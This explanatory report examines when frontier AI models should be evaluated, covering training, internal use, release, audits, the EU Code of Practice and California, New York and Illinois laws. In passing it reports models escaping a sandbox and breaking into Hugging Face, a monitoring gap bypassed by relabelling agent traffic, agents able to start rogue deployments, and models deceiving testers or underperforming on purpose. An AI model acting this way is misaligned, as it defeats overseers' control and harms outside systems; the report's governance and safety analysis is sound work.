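# When to test frontier AI models: scheduled reviews, event-driven tests and the checks between them

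## What is checked and how the checks can be timed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, build such models, sell access to them and use them in their own research. The skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help somebody break into a network or build a weapon, and developers often do not foresee which skills a new model will have. So developers, outside evaluators and some governments check the models for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards, and they have recently begun to check the companies too. They want assurance, which means evidence-based grounds for confidence that a model and its safeguards are as safe as the developer claims. The timing of these checks matters because a company's own staff may use a model for weeks before its release,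 and even a thorough test just before release comes too late for anything the model did in that time.

### The life of a model

When planning a model, a company decides how large it will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing power to use. The model can't be tested yet, but *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to evaluate earlier and smaller models and use the results to forecast what the planned training would produce.

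The next stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, developers at this stage feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which consists of a vast set of numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test much as they would test a finished model.

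Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and run tests between rounds until the model performs as they want. The same survey found that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, rather than from size alone. A test at the end of pre-training is therefore a poorer guide to the finished model than it used to be.

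Developers usually start using a model internally before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it lasted roughly half a year. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public learned of the model on 7 April. Staff may also use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters that customers get. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can also keep using a model internally without ever releasing it.

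At release, the company makes the model available to outsiders, either through an app or programming interface that it controls or as weights that anyone can download. Customers normally get a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. After release, the company updates the model by training it a little more, connecting it to new tools or changing its filters. The model is retired when the company stops offering it, though nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. In practice the stages overlap, and an update can send a released model back into post-training.

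### The model, the systems around it and the company's decisions

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what is worth checking into three layers. The model layer is the model's abilities and behaviour, including how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. The system layer is the technical and organisational arrangements around the model, including who has access, what the logs record, whether anyone responds to an alarm, and how well the company protects the weights. The governance layer is the company's decisions, such as who may approve a release, who can stop one, and what the board is told.

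Evaluators who look at one layer can easily miss a fault in another. In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, placed one of its staff inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools). This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and records. One flaw, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring entirely, which evaluators could not have discovered by questioning the model.

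Written policies can mislead in the same way. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which let attackers in.

The layers also differ in how long a finding stays true. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). They expect findings about governance to last longest, because decision rights rarely change, and they put systems in between. This ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it may overstate how long findings about systems last. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers often put new models into internal use, give those models access to more tools and change the monitoring. Core logging and access control may well stay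 the same for a year, but the permissions of internal agents will probably change sooner.

### Tests, audits and risk reports

In a capability test, evaluators find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several methods: automated question sets, tasks in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a computer system, long sessions with domain experts, and trials that compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. Evaluators may have to get around the model's safeguards first, because a model can refuse a task that it is able to do.

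In a safeguard test, evaluators play the attacker and try to extract help that the filters and refusals should block. Developers connect the two kinds of test through capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The argument for safety can rest on what the model cannot do until it reaches a threshold, after which the argument depends heavily on whether the safeguards work. Neither kind of test establishes whether a model would do harm that nobody asked for. To examine this, Shevlane and colleagues proposed alignment evaluations, which test how a model is inclined to use its abilities, for example whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it.

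An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor may run capability tests, but may also read board papers and interview staff. Companies can also have internal auditors, who report to the board. Either way, an auditor needs something definite to audit against, and that is often missing. It is hard to judge whether a company has crossed a risk threshold that the company has not yet settled. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites OpenAI's first safety framework, which called its own risk thresholds "speculative".

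A risk report is a developer's published account of the overall risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a report on internal use set out the means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. Such a report may draw on dozens of tests, but the company is still making its own case, so somebody else has to check the argument. METR (2026) did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on risks from automated research and development, publishing a review and then an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because the internal teams know their systems best.

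### Why a result does not last

All of these checks are limited because each result describes one version of a model, in one setting, on one date, and all three change. The AI Security Institute calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot". After about its first year of testing, it judged the science too young to certify any system as safe.

The version changes with every round of training. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stretch of post-training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which its outputs mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators who tested an early checkpoint and a late one would have seen noticeably different behaviour under the same model name.

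The setting changes when a company doesn't change the weights but gives the model web search, lets it take in longer documents, or allows customers to fine-tune it. The AI Security Institute considers all of these possible reasons for a new test.

A risk assessment can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Outsiders publish better software for running agents or find new ways around the safeguards, and attackers learn. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans using its model were still "very much in the loop"; by November it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A risk assessment from that summer would have relied on a view of attackers that was outdated by the end of autumn.

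Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. This is an informed estimate, as nobody has measured the rate. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version, safety settings and route of deployment, and withdrawing or downgrading the finding once a condition no longer holds. The difficulty is deciding which changes are material, meaning large enough that people can no longer rely on the earlier result. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed answer.

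### Four ways to time a check

Cars go through all four.

A *lifecycle test* takes place before or at a planned step, such as the start of training, the start of internal use or a release. Examples include the car maker's crash test before a new model goes on sale and the pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

A *periodic review* follows a fixed calendar regardless of model releases, like a car's yearly roadworthiness inspection. METR designed its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to be repeatable at intervals for each company. With only one edition so far, it does not yet have a regular schedule.

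An *event-driven test* follows a change or incident whose date was not known in advance. Its trigger is the condition, written down beforehand, that prompts the test. In a recent case, OpenAI's internal models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026, though there was no published trigger for doing so. They had planned to spend two days there but took six.

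*Continuous assessment* has no planned end. A car's dashboard warning lights are a familiar example. For a frontier model, it can mean automated monitoring or evaluators who stay on site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an outside team and giving it desks, company laptops and ongoing access.

Many real checks fit none of these because no rule set their timing. Charnock and colleagues call them ad hoc, and count METR's three weeks at Anthropic among them. Ad hoc checks are easy to set up and useful for trying out a method, but a developer that chooses when to run one may pick a time when it expects good results.

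The literature uses these terms inconsistently, mostly when discussing releases. A company plans its releases, so most people would call the test before one scheduled. Yet Brundage and colleagues list new releases beside serious incidents among the events that trigger a review. The AI Security Institute writes of testing "at intervals" across a model's life, but its examples include events that can't be scheduled, such as a third party discovering a new way round safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues suggest evaluations at regular intervals, which sounds periodic, but only during a training run.

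Keeping lifecycle tests separate from periodic reviews and event-driven tests is cleaner, because the timing of each depends on something different. The company sets the date of a release and can move it. A periodic review keeps its calendar date even if a release is delayed, and a test prompted by an incident cannot be scheduled in advance. If a programme schedules checks only around releases, a company that releases nothing for a year faces no check that year, however capable the models it uses internally.

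### From release tests to reviews of internal use

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that both developers and outsiders evaluate models before and during training, before deployment and after it. Company policies adopted much of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they typically placed evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Outside evaluators mostly got access shortly before a release. The UK institute, which began building its testing team in November 2023, worked with companies on pre-deployment tests and called for testing across the whole life cycle as a later, more sophisticated step. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized the emphasis on release, arguing that a pre-deployment test does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. In November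 2025 METR announced that it would periodically assess whole companies instead of single models, and it published the Frontier Risk Report in the first half of 2026. After getting access to the most capable internal models at four companies, METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Part of the evidence came from METR's three weeks inside Anthropic. That work and the OpenAI investigation that summer were the first embedded assessments of internal use, and both were short, narrow and thinly staffed.

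## Choosing the points in a model's life at which to test

Every test takes staff time and computing power, and some hold up other work, so testers have to choose when to test. A test is worth running if the next step is hard to undo, if more people or systems are about to gain access to the model, if the model's abilities may have jumped, or if the result could still change a decision, since a test that comes after all the decisions have been made is research rather than a safeguard.

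A developer that can quickly change or withdraw a deployment can keep gathering evidence while people use the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the big developers. The Forum adds that this mainly helps with harms that build up gradually, since a sudden, severe harm leaves no time to withdraw the model.

Exposure rises most at release, but it also rises when a research team hands a model to the rest of the company or connects it to the internet. Jumps in ability are harder to schedule around. The Forum advises light testing for models that improve slightly on an earlier one, and earlier, more thorough testing for large jumps.

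Developers need to plan ahead to be able to pause training or delay a release after a bad test result. Shevlane and colleagues advise them not to promise customers or investors that a model will be out on a certain date, and to line up other projects that can use the chips if a training run has to pause. A company that has taken neither precaution will find it expensive to act on a bad result, however early the result arrives.

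### Before training

Before training, the developer wants to know whether the planned model is likely to be dangerous and whether its safeguards will be ready in time. Shevlane and colleagues suggest studying how behaviour changes with scale across smaller models, especially any unwanted traits that get worse as models grow. The developer can then go ahead, train a smaller model, change the data or the method, or wait.

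Large developers start many training runs and can't study them all. The Forum reports that some set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, and exempt models below it from dangerous-capability tests unless they are specialised, for example in biological sequences. Above the threshold, staff look for signs of a coming jump in capability, such as a new algorithm that achieves more with the same chips, or plans to launch the model in the company's most capable product series. If they expect a jump, they may work out the likely threats beforehand and remove some of the training data.

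All of this is forecasting. It works best for abilities that improve smoothly with scale and worst for unexpected skills, which worry people most. Shevlane and colleagues nevertheless thought that in a mature governance system a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator, who would then be using considerable power on the basis of a forecast.

### At checkpoints during training

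During training, evaluators can check whether the model is developing as forecast, and the company can decide whether to continue, adjust or pause. The Forum describes a lighter alternative to the regular tests that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, in which developers watch "leading indicators" such as scores on standard question sets or perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. If these depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the company investigates. If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, it can tighten security for the rest of the run and add safeguards before staff start using the model. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

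Behaviour can change a good deal between checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues report that mentions of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% of the outputs of OpenAI's o3. Their figures cover only one model and one behaviour, and they don't measure how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They also don't show that dangerous abilities change as fast. They are still reason enough not to assume that a finding about behaviour at an early checkpoint holds for the finished model.

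Testing several versions is one remedy, and OpenAI had tried it with an earlier model, GPT-4o. According to an account of the company's practice in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on the model before its launch. They had several months with snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. This kind of access lets testers check whether a weakness they found in one version is still there in a later one.

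A high score on a checkpoint test is a warning, but a low score may mean only that the model can't yet take the test properly. The Forum cautions that a standard question set may reveal little about an early model that has not been through fine-tuning, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions. Frequent testing also tempts developers to train the model until its score looks better. Shevlane and colleagues ask them to fix the underlying problem instead of superficially improving the results.

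OpenAI has recently tied formal decisions to this stage. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, regardless of deployment plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, which the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

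A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards good answers. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

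The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before starting or continuing a run, the team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the set time, training pauses automatically. These are OpenAI's own rules, which it was still introducing when it published them, and its own executives hold the vetoes. But the rules do tie tests during training to a decision, because a named person has to decide whether the run continues.

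### Before internal use

The test before internal use should establish whether staff can use the model on the company's real systems without serious harm from the model or from an insider using it. The results help the company decide who can use the model, what it may access, and what monitoring must be running on the first day.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computer environments. At internal deployment, it tests alignment and watches the model's behaviour closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale. This division is sensible because the users at internal deployment are a small group of employees the company knows, while the model is still new to everyone.

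A sandbox test can't show how a model will behave over weeks of work with real permissions, or whether the company's monitoring would catch a problem. Charnock and colleagues make this criticism of most outside testing so far, in which evaluators query a model through an interface and never see the systems around it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats fixed tests as one of several methods, alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and internal use.

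Testing also exposes the company and others to the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal testing, so a rule that only required a test before internal use would not have prevented the break-in. Evaluators need to know that the sandbox can contain a strong model before they put one inside it.

### Before release

At release, the company needs to know whether it can safely give outsiders access to the model, and on what terms. Shevlane and colleagues divide this into two questions, whether to deploy the model at all and which guardrails to use. Evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards to test capabilities and the finished version to test the safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A committee of OpenAI's leaders recommends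 the safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects them.

How long testing takes depends on how close the model is to a threshold. The Forum estimates that a mostly automated comparison with earlier models takes days. Testing for specific skills that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying.

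The companies commit only loosely to letting outsiders test their models. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to work with third parties "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*, which includes external evaluations in risk assessments "as appropriate". Neither phrase ties an outside test to a particular step, so each company can choose when to allow one.

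Even a good release test can't cover everything that a very large number of users will try. People find new applications and ways of prompting, and the model may interact with other companies' agents. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, with a small early deployment providing evidence for the next, larger one.

### Before publishing weights

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them later if the decision proves wrong. Before publication, evaluators therefore need to ask what a capable outsider could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

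The Forum describes two ways to clear a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. A developer can show that the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, provided the new model will have the same safeguards. The second argument does not work for a model whose weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

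Test results can also go out of date. The Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. A company that hosts its model can then retest it and restrict access, but a company that has published the weights can do little. Evaluators should therefore leave a generous margin below any threshold, though nobody can reliably work out how large it should be.

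### After updates and new tools

After a model is updated, earlier test results may no longer hold. Shevlane and colleagues argue that there is reason to test after deployment even without an update, because users may uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The developer then has to write new tests for that behaviour, since rerunning the old ones would miss it again.

OpenAI has a written rule for some of these changes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sits alongside the Preparedness Framework and covers models subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its report on a model if post-training changes what the model can do or if new integrations raise the risk. Revising a report doesn't necessarily require new tests, though it is hard to see how a company could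 do it honestly without running some.

The result of testing an update informs the decision to ship it, hold it or roll it back. Small changes can add up unnoticed if evaluators compare each version only with the one before. They would do better to compare every update with the last fully tested version.

### The case for making release the main test

If a government can require only one test, there are good reasons to hold it just before release. The people most likely to misuse a model in large numbers have few resources and can't use it until it is widely available, and the Forum accepts that developers can address this danger close to launch. The model and its safeguards are also nearly final by then, so the result describes what the public will get. Finally, a regulator can see when a company has released a model without a test, but can't easily see when internal use begins.

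On 8 December 2026 Microsoft asked for a law requiring government testing before release for models at what it calls the "true frontier". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that developers evaluate their models, qualified third parties assess them and, for the most consequential risks, governments test them. Microsoft argues that models at the true frontier may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable in judging them. This is a strong point, because a developer without access to secret weapons research may be unable to tell whether its model's answer to a weapons question is any good.

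Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's plan would let the US government halt a release it considers too dangerous, and that the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to act in the first half of 2027. According to The Next Web, five companies currently volunteer their models for testing before deployment by a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power to block a release.

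Legal force alone would not make the test a good one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different American proposal, in which the same office would have to test models before release but could not block them. If the office missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the office's capacity. The power to halt releases that Microsoft proposes would let the office block a model, but an office with too few staff to find the danger would have no reason to use it. Microsoft does ask governments to invest in expertise and secure facilities.

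Constantin reports that the plan also exempts open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. The concern is fair, and many such models are probably well below the frontier. But the exemption depends on how a model is released, not on what it can do, so it would also apply to a powerful model when its weights are released, the one step nobody can reverse. Exempting models below a capability level would protect small developers while still covering powerful open-weight models.

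### The case that release is too late

The main objection to tying tests to release is that a frontier model is already in use by the time anyone applies to release it. METR made this argument in early 2025, when it was largely about what might happen. By October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute had come to a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development, and finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

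Some dangers can arise before the public has access to a model. The Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, lists a model that takes unexpected actions on its own, a model that can deceive its testers, and a model so useful to a sophisticated adversary that someone steals the weights during training. Charnock and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents evaded oversight, escaped their sandboxes and reached outside systems before receiving any meaningful independent scrutiny. They also note that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of their own AI research. Months before a government evaluator sees a model with a hidden fault, that model could therefore be writing the tests for its successor.

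Microsoft partly concedes the point by asking, in its paper, for graduated limits on autonomous AI research. Companies do this research internally whether or not they release anything, so a release test does not cover it.

### What earlier tests cost

Opponents of earlier tests have three main complaints: delay, secrecy and confusion over versions.

The simplest objection to testing a model before internal use is the delay. While the company waits for evaluators, its staff, including the safety team, can't use the model in their work. If the model is only slightly better than the last one, evaluators can run a short test comparing the two, which takes days. If it seems to be a large jump, the delay could be weeks, but a delay that long is also easiest to justify for such a model.

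Testing early also puts confidential information at risk. Evaluators who arrive early see unreleased models, and those who work on site come across other confidential material, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues add that companies fear evaluators will discover improprieties that could harm their reputation or lead to legal action. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. This objection is somewhat weaker now that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, since companies that can accept such access should also be able to accept a test of an unreleased model.

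The dispute over versions is harder to settle. A company may be training one version, running another with its staff and preparing a third for customers, and some staff may have a helpful-only variant. If evaluators find a problem in March, the company can reply in April that the model has since changed. That may be true, as o3's changing behaviour suggests. The Forum acknowledges that testing models during training raises technical problems that need more research. A workable rule would be to test the least restricted version that anyone is about to use, record exactly which version it was, and require the developer to show that later changes have removed any problem found. Waiting until release would not avoid the dispute, because companies keep updating models after release.

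The two camps are partly arguing about different dangers. Misuse by large numbers of people becomes serious at release, while a model that acts on its own, or that a foreign state might steal, is dangerous as soon as it works. A company that uses its models heavily in its own research needs to test their abilities and behaviour fully before internal use, then test again before release, concentrating on safeguards and anything that has changed. A company that does little with its models before selling them could reasonably put most of its effort into the later test.

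### Two tests at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* follows an invented developer, Unicorn AI, through a year under an invented law. Unicorn plans a training run that would use about four times the law's computing power threshold. The law requires an outside evaluation before the company uses a finished model internally and another before it releases the model to the public, but it does not require a test of the training run.

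Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it plans to start using the model internally. A team of specialists from a national laboratory tests the version without safeguards in an isolated environment that the government controls. The team uses tools and tests that Unicorn has never seen. It has 30 days, and can get more only for cause and in writing. If the team finds nothing, Unicorn may begin internal use.

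In the story, the team has better tools than Unicorn's own testers and gets the model further on cyberattack tasks, past a threshold that Unicorn had placed it just below. Unicorn replies that its existing safeguards are enough, and the team disagrees. The government's chief examiner at the company sends a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. It offers a more thorough method of drawing out the model's cyber skills, a rerun of its own tests and extra safeguards for internal use. Meanwhile, Unicorn stops using the model internally, as its own published safety framework requires. The exchange takes a few weeks.

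If the test starts on the day of the notice and uses all 30 days, 15 days remain before internal use is due to begin. The response can take seven of those, leaving eight for the rerun and the new safeguards, so any serious finding will probably delay internal use. That is acceptable for a safety test, but a company should plan for it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the public learned of it. On Unicorn's timetable, Anthropic would have had to give notice, with a model ready to test, 45 days before those 42 days began.

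Americans for Responsible Innovation requires the second test but does not describe how it would go. If the weights had not changed much, the evaluators could reuse most of the first test's findings about the model's abilities and spend their time on the finished product. They would need to check whether outsiders could get past the refusals and filters and use the cyber skills that the first team found. Safeguards that were adequate for Unicorn's staff, whom the company can identify and dismiss, might well be inadequate for anonymous customers.

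The scenario is an advocate's illustration in which evaluators always arrive on time. Unicorn is the twelfth company covered by the law. If each of the twelve produced four new frontier models a year, and each model had two 30-day tests, the government would have to run 96 tests a year, with about eight under way at any one time.

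## Dates that laws and government testing programmes fix

The law in the Unicorn AI scenario requires an outside test before internal use and another before release. As of December 2026, no law in the EU or the United States requires either. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code of practice under which signatories test their models at set points. California, New York and Illinois have set many dates in law, but nearly all are deadlines for documents. The US and British governments test models before release when the developer agrees. Anyone designing a testing programme should therefore check whether each legal deadline requires a test or only a report.

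### The EU Code up to release

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the companies that provide them: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into steps, many with dates.

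Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them by requesting information, getting access to models or ordering recalls. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

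During development, a signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, at what the Code calls trigger points. The company chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. It can base them on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model or which tools the model can use. Most of these evaluations are therefore lifecycle tests or periodic reviews. The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points or maximum gap between them, so a company could choose a few widely spaced ones if it could justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

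The only fixed date is the day the company places the model on the market, and it must complete a full risk assessment before then. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The analysis must include model evaluations that are at least state of the art, along with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Charnock and colleagues point to an appendix that also requires evaluations by qualified independent evaluators. A company that relies on an exception must explain why in its report to the AI Office.

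This duty requires a test, and the Code includes some protection against a superficial one. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also allow a safety margin for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable and does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

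The company must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls under these rules, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office the Model Report, which sets out the assessment and the reasons for going ahead, by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Customers may then have the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

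### The EU Code after release

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power when the model is used, and better evaluation methods. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved only a similar model, so a failure at one developer can oblige a rival to re-examine its own model. The signatory must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for an update.

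Each of these updates requires a new full assessment, though the company may again reuse whatever still holds. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For unplanned changes, the Code requires only an update "within a reasonable amount of time".

The Code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. The company can skip this if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. The last exception weakens the schedule considerably, because if only attackers' tools have improved, the company has to update the report only when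 something undermines it.

The company must assess the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason for concern. It must check whether its procedures still suit its models and whether its staff have followed them. This review of risk management doesn't require any new model tests.

Suppose a company releases its best model in the EU on 1 March 2027. It must approve its framework by 15 February and finish the full assessment before 1 March. The company sends the AI Office the Model Report on 1 March, or by 22 March if it uses the extension. If it plans to add a tool in June that materially changes what the model can do, it must reassess the model before launching the tool. Without any such update, the next report is due by 1 September. The framework assessment is due by 1 March 2028.

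### Release reports in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not start until 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trained a very capable model with less computation would fall outside all three.

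In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help someone make a weapon, act criminally without human oversight or escape control, in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Illinois has the same requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York's requirements for transparency reports and frameworks are identical to California's.

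SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it does not require any particular test before release. If a developer commits in its framework to a biology test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law, but a vaguer commitment creates a weaker duty. The developer also sets out in the framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so it largely defines for itself what counts as a material change.

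Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty, provided someone checks the evidence. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

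An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual independent audit of large developers' safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version has no audit requirement. The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write further rules.

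### Yearly reviews and the Illinois audit

A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Companies submit these summaries through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

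Illinois copies both duties, though a developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries appears to need the state agency's agreement. It also adds the first compulsory audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

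A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

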